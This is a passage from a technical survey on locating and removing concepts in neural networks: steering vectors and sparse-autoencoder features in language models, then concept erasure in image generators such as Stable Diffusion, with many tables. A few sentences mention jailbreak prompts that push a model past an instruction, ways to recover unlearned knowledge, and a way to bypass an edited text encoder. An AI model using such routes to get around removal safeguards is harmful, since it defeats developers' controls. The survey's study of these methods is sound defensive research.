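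A curved set causes a similar problem. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), projecting out Monday's direction leaves only the vertical coordinate. This is 0 for Monday, 0.78 for Tuesday, 0.97 for Wednesday, 0.43 for Thursday, −0.43 for Friday, −0.97 for Saturday and −0.78 for Sunday. All seven values differ, so a probe could still identify every day, including Monday. The average of the seven points is the centre of the circle, so comparing text that mentions a weekday with text that doesn't might reveal no direction in this plane.

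Editing a single direction also fails if another concept shares it. Projecting out the dog direction shortened the wolf vector, which had a cosine of 0.8 with it. Adding the dog direction with α = −4 lowers the wolf reading by 3.2 on every input, whether or not the input mentions a dog.

Language models contain circles of this kind. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude form a reducible feature because they can vary independently. A set of dog breeds with one direction each is also reducible, because a dog has only one breed and the directions therefore never occur together. A circle of weekdays can't be split in either way. Engels and colleagues found circles for days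 and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders had found. Their interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months.

A circle in the activations can represent separate states rather than a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and rapidly between days. The space between two days didn't encode the time of day, since 99.8 per cent of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. They conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. This changes little for removal, because seven points on a circle still span two dimensions. It matters more for steering, because an activation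 halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything.

### What predicts successful steering

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how well steering works. They subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows a behaviour, and plotted the difference against seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these points. Because some of the strengths are negative, it measures suppression of the behaviour as well as promotion.

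Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. Its effect varied widely, even between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets it moved the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. This was partly because steering often worked better towards one answer label, such as "Yes" or option B, even though the training examples had balanced labels. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of the two models they tested tended to be easy to steer in the other.

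Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the activations. In Llama 2 7B, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. In the first two-dimensional example above, each difference has a cosine similarity of 1 with the average difference, compared with 0.71 in the example with two forms. Steering also worked better where the two classes were further apart along the line through their averages, relative to the spread within each class.

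They also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The formats worked about equally well, but the cosine similarities between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. So a vector that steers a behaviour may not be the only direction that carries it, and projecting it out could leave others in place.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

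SNR = |s|² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

This ratio is 16/(1 + 1) = 8 in the first two-dimensional example and 8/(8 + 0) = 1 in the example with two forms. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. An estimate of how many dimensions the paired differences span predicted steerability weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39.

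To find out why the ratio works, the researchers generated artificial activations from overlapping features whose true directions they knew. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the average difference recovered the target feature's true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not with how much the features overlapped (−0.01).

This second result largely follows from the study's design, so it doesn't show that entanglement is unimportant. The other features had the same distribution in both classes, so they cancelled out in the difference between the class averages, however much they overlapped. In real data, a second concept may be more common in examples that contain the first, and the steering vector then includes both. The study also didn't measure collateral damage, which the proofs predict overlap will affect. These predictors indicate whether steering will change the targeted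 behaviour, and a vector could score well on all of them while damaging everything else represented along its direction.

### Training on toxic text to make toxicity removable

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes toxicity harder to remove from the model later. They reasoned that a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along directions that more common concepts also use. Steering away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too, and adding toxic text to the training data might reduce the overlap.

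They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Entanglement uses the absolute value of the cosine because features with opposite directions share an axis. In the pentagon of five features, features two corners apart have a cosine of −0.81, so every feature has an entanglement of 0.81. When N features share M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

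The toy experiment used a small transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three artificial processes that each produced four distinct sequences, for a total of 12 features. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this case. Li and colleagues varied how much of the data came from one process and trained ten models on each mixture. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8, so they still didn't have directions of their own.

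They then trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch, two for each data mixture. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Posts from 4chan, a forum with a great deal of abusive content, made up 0 to 25 per cent of the data in steps of five points, bringing the totals to between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. Linear probes on the attention heads detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the models trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in those with none. Probes on more heads also reached high accuracy, which helps because the steering method changes only the best heads.

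This method, inference-time intervention, shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads along directions related to toxicity. An automatic rater gave scores from 0 to 100 to the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, a measure of unintended damage to the model.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
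|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model was with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up ten per cent of the training data. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic, though still less toxic than the clean model.

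The 4chan text also helped with methods other than steering. When the researchers prompted the models to avoid toxic content, the score on Real Toxicity Prompts was 24.84 with 10 per cent 4chan text and 31.00 without. After direct preference optimisation, which trains the weights on preferred and rejected answers, the scores were 13.02 and 29.67. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning, with scores of 25.78 and 28.00.

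The results are more mixed when steering does similar damage to both models. The 10 per cent model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these strengths, the 10 per cent model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

The evidence that lower entanglement caused the improvement is also indirect. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy transformer. In OLMo they measured probe accuracy, which shows how well a direction separates toxic from harmless text but not how much other concepts use that direction. Better separation alone could explain the result, in line with what Braun and colleagues found. Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10 per cent model, compared with 0.28 in the clean one. If lower entanglement were the only difference, the loss should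 have risen less in the 10 per cent model, though the same setting also reduced toxicity more in that model.

The experiment distinguishes between a model's toxicity without steering and how easily steering can remove that toxicity. The model whose toxicity was easiest to steer away was also the more toxic one without steering.

### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

Steering vectors require labelled examples of the concept, while a sparse autoencoder provides a dictionary of directions in advance. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes f·d to the reconstructed activation. Setting f to a chosen value c adds (c − f)d to the model's activation vector h, so switching the feature off (c = 0) subtracts f·d. If the intervention applies only where the feature is active, the model processes text that doesn't activate the feature exactly as before.

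In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried steering and switching off features in two small Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, using only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. One feature responded to text about evolution and adaptation, with a maximum activation of 10.88. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on a related question. When it was set to about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99.

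Setting a feature with an activation of 10 to −20 moves h three times as far as switching the feature off would, because it pushes the activation well past zero instead of only removing the feature's contribution. The confident wrong answer also suggests that the intervention interfered with the model's computation more than it removed information, since a model that lacked the information should spread probability across several answers.

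With 10 to 20 features, the method suppressed about as many answers as RMU, but it did more damage on unrelated multiple-choice questions and less on web text. Farrell and colleagues also kept the original features as triggers but pushed the activations in random directions. In one model this made the suppression much weaker, so the features' own directions mattered. In the other, random directions worked just as well, so the features may only have detected the topic.

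*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added to doubts about steering with sparse autoencoder features. It compared methods for making a model write about a given concept. This is the opposite of removing a concept, but it tests the same directions. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine use of the concept, fluency and how well the text follows the instruction. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075, the difference of means 0.322 and sparse autoencoder features 0.191.

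The choice of features explains part of this poor result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. Input features typically appear in early layers and output features in late ones. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output raised the score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546, close to the 0.602 of LoRA, which trains small additional weight matrices. The score before filtering was already higher than in *AxBench*, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain over that result.

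This distinction may also help explain why switching features off can fail. Farrell and colleagues chose features by how often they were active on the unwanted text, which favours features that detect a topic. A concept can also be split over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering when the selection also includes features with similar representations, so if only one of these features is switched off, the others could still represent the concept.

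Later results are more favourable. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and came close to LoRA's score, but not to prompting's. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on those in *AxBench*, so some of the improvement may be due to simpler concepts. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering interventions to suppress concepts. These interventions kept working against jailbreak prompts that made the model ignore an instruction to avoid the concept.

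### Using features as a detector

The best removal results from sparse autoencoders come from methods that decide when to intervene. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) combines selected features with a classifier and reports less collateral damage than leading methods that retrain the weights. ARIA, which Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, uses the features only for detection. A linear classifier scores them as the model generates text. If the score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise, the original model continues unchanged.

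Errors can therefore come only from the detector. If it misses 2 per cent of the unwanted cases and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others, the average leak is at most 2 per cent of the worst possible leak, and the average damage is at most 1 per cent of the worst possible damage. On two small models, ARIA suppressed answers about cybersecurity while keeping the MMLU score within 1 per cent of the original.

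A detector like this can work even when two concepts share most of a direction, as long as some combination of features still distinguishes them. In the terms of the earlier proofs, ARIA requires the concept to be detectable but not separately removable.

### Why a run-time change is not durable

All of these interventions leave the concept in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. The interventions can therefore work when a company runs the model on its own servers and shows customers only the answers, but not when others can download the model. Three attempts to recover the knowledge changed ARIA's results by less than 1 per cent, but ARIA resists such attempts only while the detector is running.

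A projection can be made part of the weights. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing each output matrix W with

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

prevents the components from writing anything along v. Treating the token embeddings and any added constants in the same way gives the same result as projecting at every layer while the model runs. This edit survives copying, but the earlier steps that recognised the concept may still work, and further training can restore the missing part of W.

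*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sparse autoencoder features to guide retraining. It selects features that are much more active on unwanted text than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains the model to reduce those features on the unwanted text while keeping its activations on the harmless text close to the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 68.3 to 30.9 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 per cent, whereas RMU lowered it to 67.8.

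These scores come from the model's answers, so they don't show whether the knowledge remains in its activations. The autoencoder stays fixed during the retraining, and the loss only rewards lower activity in the selected features. The retraining could lower that activity by moving the information to directions that those features don't detect.

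## Where image generators hold styles and objects

An image generator can store a concept such as Van Gogh's style in its text encoder, its denoiser or both. Removing the concept from one may leave it intact in the other, so researchers have tried to find out what each part contributes. They started with tracing methods developed for language models.

### Causal tracing in a diffusion model

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, using captions such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh". They added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer matched the caption, and then restored one layer's activations at a time from a run without the noise. When the layer was in the denoiser, which runs many times for each picture, they restored it at every step.

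A language model assigns a probability to its answer, but a picture has no such number. The researchers therefore used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same vector space, to score how closely each picture matched its caption. A layer's effect is the difference between the scores of the restored and corrupted pictures. To set a threshold for the score, they asked people to judge pictures for ten captions per attribute, then used the lowest average score of any layer whose restoration had worked.

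Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image's representation in stages and then expands it. It contains cross-attention layers, residual layers, and self-attention layers, in which positions in the image exchange information. Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions across 70 layers. They found that layers throughout the network could restore the picture, with more of them in the expanding half.

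Which layer mattered also depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. Restoring other cross-attention layers had little effect, which is surprising because the prompt enters the denoiser through them.

These results show which layers can carry a style, but not which weights store it. Partway through the run without noise, the picture is already taking on Van Gogh's style, so copying a layer's activations also copies information about that picture.

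The result for the text encoder was much simpler. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, but for all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer restored the picture, and it did so at the last token of the subject.

### Editing one matrix in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used this result to design an edit called DiffQuickFix, which changes only the output matrix of that first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, it makes the layer treat "Van Gogh" as "painting". Let k be the vector that reaches the matrix for "Van Gogh", and v the matrix's original output for "painting". With N such pairs and original weights W₀, the edit minimises

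Σᵢ |Wkᵢ − vᵢ|² + λ|W − W₀|²

The first term asks for the new outputs, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. Because the layer's output is linear in W, the best weights have an exact formula:

W = (λW₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

As with ROME, the side effects depend on how much the keys overlap. If the edit uses one pair, the vectors have length 1 and λ is small, a word whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the vector for "Van Gogh" receives about half of the change.

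The edit took less than a second, about a thousandth of the time fine-tuning methods took, and reduced how closely the pictures matched the erased style or object by about as much. It could also remove ten concepts at once with similar scores. When the researchers updated the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' CLIP score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and their score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

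Applying the same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect. Tracing therefore predicted where editing would work, unlike in the language models that Hase and colleagues studied. The difference may come from the editing methods. ROME searches for any layer output that makes the model give the new answer, so it has a good chance of succeeding at many layers. DiffQuickFix can only replace a layer's output for one word with the same layer's output for another, so it can't do much at a layer whose output hardly affects the picture. Because DiffQuickFix is similar to the tracing experiment, the agreement between them is weaker evidence about where the model stores styles and objects than it first appears.

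The edit also leaves every weight in the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still generate the style. Suppose the text encoder used to turn "Van Gogh" into a vector that makes the denoiser generate swirling skies. After the edit, the encoder produces the vector for "painting" instead, but the denoiser would still generate swirling skies if it received the old vector. Another phrase might produce a vector close to the old one, or someone could bypass the encoder and supply the old vector directly.

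One of Basu and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They added noise to the entire text embedding, but restoring the activations of certain denoiser layers still produced pictures close to the originals. The denoiser can therefore produce a concept without an intact text embedding if it receives suitable activations another way. However, the restored activations came from a run with the intact prompt, and the researchers did not repeat the test on an edited model, so direct evidence has to come from tests for surviving concepts.

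### Newer models and a different test

Only some models have a single important layer in the text encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. Results from tracing the denoisers also varied between models. About 5 per cent of the layers in SD-XL's denoiser could restore the image, but no layer in DeepFloyd's had a strong effect.

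They therefore introduced LocoGen, which withholds a concept from a few layers instead of restoring it in one. Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the concept, such as "a painting", while the others still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those layers control it. The method tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks for the smallest size that works. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so LocoGen tests 15 neighbouring pairs instead of all 120 possible ones.

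The next table lists the first layer of each group. "Facts" means things like who is president. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney.

| Model | Styles | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Varies by prompt | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

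The groups contained two or three layers in the Stable Diffusion models and at most five of the 70 layers in SD-XL. Styles and objects had separate locations in SD-XL but began at the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so there is no general "style layer". Fine-tuning on different pictures did not change where OpenJourney held styles and objects.

Five people rated how much the attribute had changed in each of 132 pairs of pictures, from 1 (not at all) to 5. They gave a rating above 1 in 92.58 per cent of cases, but many of these changes were partial. They gave a rating of 3 or more in 96 per cent of cases for facts, 81 per cent for objects and 64 per cent for styles. Withholding a style from the chosen layers often weakened it without removing it.

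LocoGen can succeed despite the earlier finding that cross-attention matters little, because tracing tests whether one layer is enough to produce a concept, while LocoGen tests whether the picture can show it without a group of layers. Suppose that two neighbouring cross-attention layers each contribute 1 unit of Van Gogh's style, the other layers contribute 0.7 between them, and the style becomes visible at 1.5. Restoring either of the two layers alone gives only 1 unit, so tracing detects nothing. Withholding Van Gogh's name from one of them leaves 1.7 units, so the style stays visible, but withholding it from both leaves 0.7 and removes the style.

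LocoGen also finds where the name enters the denoiser, which may not be where the appearance is stored. Both sets of results could be correct, since the cross-attention layers may pass on a short signal that later self-attention and residual layers turn into brushstrokes.

The researchers next edited the layers they had found, applying a formula like DiffQuickFix's to the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. This edit, LocoEdit, worked on all the models in the table except DeepFloyd, though it weakened styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. It often changed distinctive details of trademarked objects without replacing the whole object.

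In DeepFloyd, LocoEdit produced meaningless pictures even though LocoGen had found controlling layers for each prompt. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder. LocoEdit changes how the model responds to the last token of the subject. In CLIP, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" can summarise the whole name. In T5, the encoder DeepFloyd uses, information flows in both directions, and tokens after the name carry important information about it. LocoEdit misses that information, but changing the response to every token may destroy too much else.

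### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators use a transformer as the denoiser instead of a U-Net. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them: PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, FLUX, with 57, and SANA, with 10. Instead of trying every group of layers, they measured how much each block transfers from a word to the picture. For word j and image position i, this contribution is

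| Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ Wₒʰ |

where the sum runs over attention heads h, a is the attention that the position pays to the word, v is the word's value vector, and Wₒ is the head's output matrix. They averaged this over positions, prompts and random starting points, ranked the blocks, and then gave the highest-ranked ones a neutral prompt to check that the concept disappeared.

The results varied by model and concept. SANA concentrated its concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, feeding neutral prompts to a few blocks greatly weakened copyrighted characters, places and celebrities, but had less effect on animals.

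The number of blocks needed also varied between styles. Four blocks were enough to remove about 80 per cent of the artists' styles from PixArt-α, but Picasso's typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Simple, abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. The evidence for this is thin, because it came from asking a language model, GPT-4o, to compare lists of artists.

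The ranking is only an approximate guide. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also tried every set of six consecutive blocks. The best set lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks their method chose.

They then fine-tuned PixArt-α to forget 30 artists, one at a time. Training only five blocks removed the styles about as well as training all 28 and did less damage to other concepts. Withholding an artist's name from five blocks would not have removed every style, so training five blocks can suppress a style that more than five help to produce. As in the language-model edits, the trained blocks may have overridden what the others still contributed.

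The text encoder can also change how a transformer finds information in the prompt. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models to draw two objects in a given arrangement. With random word embeddings, one attention head read the arrangement and another read the objects' attributes. With T5, the model read both from a single token. The models performed almost perfectly either way, so the difference was not visible in their pictures. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces paths between individual features in diffusion transformers, instead of only ranking blocks. It tests its candidate paths for style and object placement by intervening on them.

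A layer can also be too coarse a unit for locating a concept. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied generators that draw a small, rough image first and then add detail at successively larger scales. Because the same layers work at every scale, the researchers located concepts by layer, scale and position in the image. They tested this by fine-tuning one such model, Infinity, to stop producing nudity on 4,703 prompts.

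| Parts of the computation used for training | Detected nudity | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 211 | 29.3 |
| Everything | 82 | 30.1 |
| Chosen by layer | 96 | 33.2 |
| Chosen by layer and scale | 87 | 31.9 |
| Chosen by layer, scale and position | 75 | 29.9 |

Choosing what to train by layer alone did worse on both measures than training everything. Choosing by location helped only when the choice also specified the scale and position. This model generates images differently from a diffusion model, so the numbers may not carry over, but the same layer of a diffusion model also functions differently at different denoising steps.

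### Neurons and sparse features

A style might depend on only some of the neurons in a layer. Basu and colleagues searched the layers chosen by LocoGen in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the neurons whose activity differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style, and switching off 100 weakened it further but also made the pictures worse. The researchers suspected that the neurons also carried information about other visual attributes.

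Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) make this their main argument against editing neurons in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They cite earlier work showing that a single neuron can respond to several concepts, and they compare the damage from two erasure methods. ConceptPrune zeroes neurons linked to the unwanted concept. Their own method uses sparse autoencoders to find features linked to that concept, then retrains one cross-attention block to produce outputs with those features reversed. The next table gives the average FID between pictures from the edited and original models on prompts without the erased concept.

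| Model | Zeroing neurons | Retraining with sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 30 steps | 197.3 | 43.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | 37.4 | 30.5 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | 27.3 | 29.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps | 81.1 | 82.3 |

Zeroing neurons did far more damage in SDXL but about the same amount in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Shared neurons could plausibly explain the SDXL result, but Xiahou and colleagues did not measure how many concepts each zeroed neuron served. They note that most erasure methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, so poor adaptation to SDXL may explain some of the damage.

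The number of weights a removal method changes is a poor guide to how much it disturbs unrelated images. In SDXL-Turbo, ConceptPrune modified 0.25 per cent of the denoiser's parameters and the sparse-feature method modified 13.64 per cent, but ConceptPrune disturbed unrelated images more when the model used four denoising steps.

Xiahou and colleagues scored each feature by comparing its share of the total activity on prompts with and without the concept. In the block containing the highest-scoring feature, they kept every feature with at least a fifth of the top score. In SDXL-Turbo, this gave two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh, eight for a church and nine for a parachute. Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features left the church in place. The researchers suggest that a church needs more features because it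 has several visual parts, such as spires and walls.

These counts depend partly on the method. It always selects one block, and only four blocks had autoencoders, so it could not have found a concept spread over several blocks. The two sets of prompts for nudity and Van Gogh differed only in the concept, but the prompts for churches and parachutes were not matched this way, so some of the extra features may represent things that tend to accompany those objects. The count for Van Gogh also rose from two to five in SDXL, even though the researchers used the same autoencoders for both models.

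### How the answer depends on the unit of measurement

Van Gogh's style is the best example of how much these answers can differ:

| Unit | Model | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Text-encoder layer | Stable Diffusion | One layer restores the style |
| Cross-attention layer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Two neighbouring layers of 16 control it |
| Transformer block | PixArt-α | Removing it takes about 12 blocks of 28 |
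| Neuron | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Switching off 100 of 1,280 removes more than switching off 50 |
| Sparse feature | SDXL-Turbo | Two features in one block pass the threshold |

Some of the differences come from the models and tests, but the same representation can also count as localised when measured by layer or direction and distributed when measured by neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents Van Gogh's style along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The style has a single direction in a single layer, but it uses every neuron. The same layer represents castles along (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the first direction. Switching off the first two neurons halves each concept's signal along its own direction, and switching off all four removes both concepts. Subtracting only the part of the layer's activity that lies along the Van Gogh direction removes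 the style and leaves castles unchanged.

An image generator may hold a church in one block but need several directions to represent it, if the spire, walls and windows each have their own feature. If twelve blocks all write the same Van Gogh direction into the residual stream, the style has one direction but is spread across those blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this kind of redundancy as common in transformers, where the components that carry a piece of information can also vary with the input.

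For erasure, the most relevant unit is the one the edit changes. If an edit switches off whole neurons, its side effects depend on what else those neurons represent. Knowing that Van Gogh occupies only two sparse features is not enough to predict those side effects.

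## Are styles harder to erase than objects?

On a widely used benchmark for image erasure, most methods removed styles more completely than objects, but two later studies, both from 2026, found styles harder to erase. The benchmark and the later studies used different models, kinds of style and definitions of success. Styles might be harder to erase because a painter's style affects the whole picture, whereas an object takes up only part of it, so a generator could spread styles over more of its components.

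### ESD and UCE

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model to steer away from a prompt. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to make two noise predictions, one with the prompt "Van Gogh" and one with an empty prompt. The difference between them is the push that the name gives to the picture. ESD then trains the model to apply the reverse push when it receives the name:

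target = ε(empty) − η[ε("Van Gogh") − ε(empty)]

Suppose that for one number in the compressed picture, the frozen copy predicts 2 with the empty prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the training target is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. The formula doesn't specify what should appear instead of the erased concept.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training. It rewrites the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention, so that the erased concept's embedding gives the output that a guide concept, such as "art", used to give. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write its objective as

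Σ|Wc − W₀g|² + λ₁Σ|Wp − W₀p|² + λ₂|W − W₀|²

where W₀ is the original matrix, c the embedding of a concept to erase, g the embedding of its guide and p the embedding of a concept to keep. This is DiffQuickFix's objective with an added term for concepts to keep, so the best W again has an exact formula. The last term, which keeps the change small, can leave part of the concept in place. With one concept to erase, none to keep, an embedding of length 1 and λ₂ = 1, the solution gives Wc = (W₀g + W₀c)/2, so half of the old output remains.

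### A benchmark where styles look easier

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, used a commercial image service to convert 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object into 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. Then they used each of nine methods to erase one concept at a time.

A concept counted as erased in a picture if the classifier gave the picture any other label. The table shows, as percentages, how often this happened and how often the classifier still recognised other concepts of the same kind and concepts of the other kind.

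| Method | Approach | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Steers away from the prompt | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| UCE | Rewrites keys and values | 98 | 60 | 48 | 94 | 39 | 35 |
| FMN | Retrains attention layers | 88 | 57 | 47 | 46 | 91 | 73 |
| CA | Trains towards a substitute | 61 | 96 | 93 | 47 | 90 | 82 |
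| SalUn | Trains selected weights towards a substitute | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| SEOT | Alters the text embedding | 57 | 95 | 84 | 23 | 96 | 83 |
| SPM | Adds small blocking adapters | 61 | 92 | 84 | 71 | 91 | 82 |
| EDiff | Retrains with a constraint to protect other output | 92 | 74 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 48 |
| SHS | Retrains weights sensitive to the concept | 96 | 80 | 43 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| Average | | 82 | 81 | 76 | 70 | 82 | 68 |

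Seven of the nine methods erased styles more completely than objects. Other styles survived the removal of a style about as well as other objects survived the removal of an object. However, objects survived the removal of a style somewhat better than styles survived the removal of an object.

A badly damaged model gets a high erasure score because the classifier stops recognising much of what the model draws. After UCE had erased one object, the classifier failed to recognise other objects 61 per cent of the time, so UCE's 94 per cent score for the target is weaker evidence of selective erasure. Subtracting the failure rate on other concepts of the same kind from the erasure score gives a rough measure of selectivity. This difference averages 63 points for styles and 51 for objects, and it is larger for styles in six of the nine methods, so collateral damage doesn't explain styles' advantage.

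The averages hide a large difference between methods. ESD, UCE and CA did better with styles on all three measures, but SalUn did better with objects on all three. This is likely partly because the methods replace the erased concept differently. ESD specifies no replacement, and its pictures of erased objects usually contained no clear object. The classifier mostly labelled them "Sea" or "Trees", which also explains why ESD had trouble erasing the sea. SalUn trains the model to draw a different concept instead. Its erased objects turned into 11 other kinds of object, and the pictures kept more of the requested style.

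Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried to erase combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. ESD erased 91 per cent of the targeted pictures, but the classifier then recognised only 5 per cent of pictures of other objects in the same style and 15 per cent of pictures of the same object in other styles. With SalUn, those two figures were 62 and 71 per cent, but it erased only 42 per cent of the targets. So erasing a style and erasing an object are not independent operations, even on pictures made by mechanically combining the two.

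### Erasing with sparse features

Styles had an even clearer lead over objects on the same benchmark with methods based on sparse autoencoders. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on a different cross-attention block of the benchmark's generator. At every denoising step, each block produces a 16-by-16 grid of 1,280-dimensional vectors, and its autoencoder treats each vector as a separate example.

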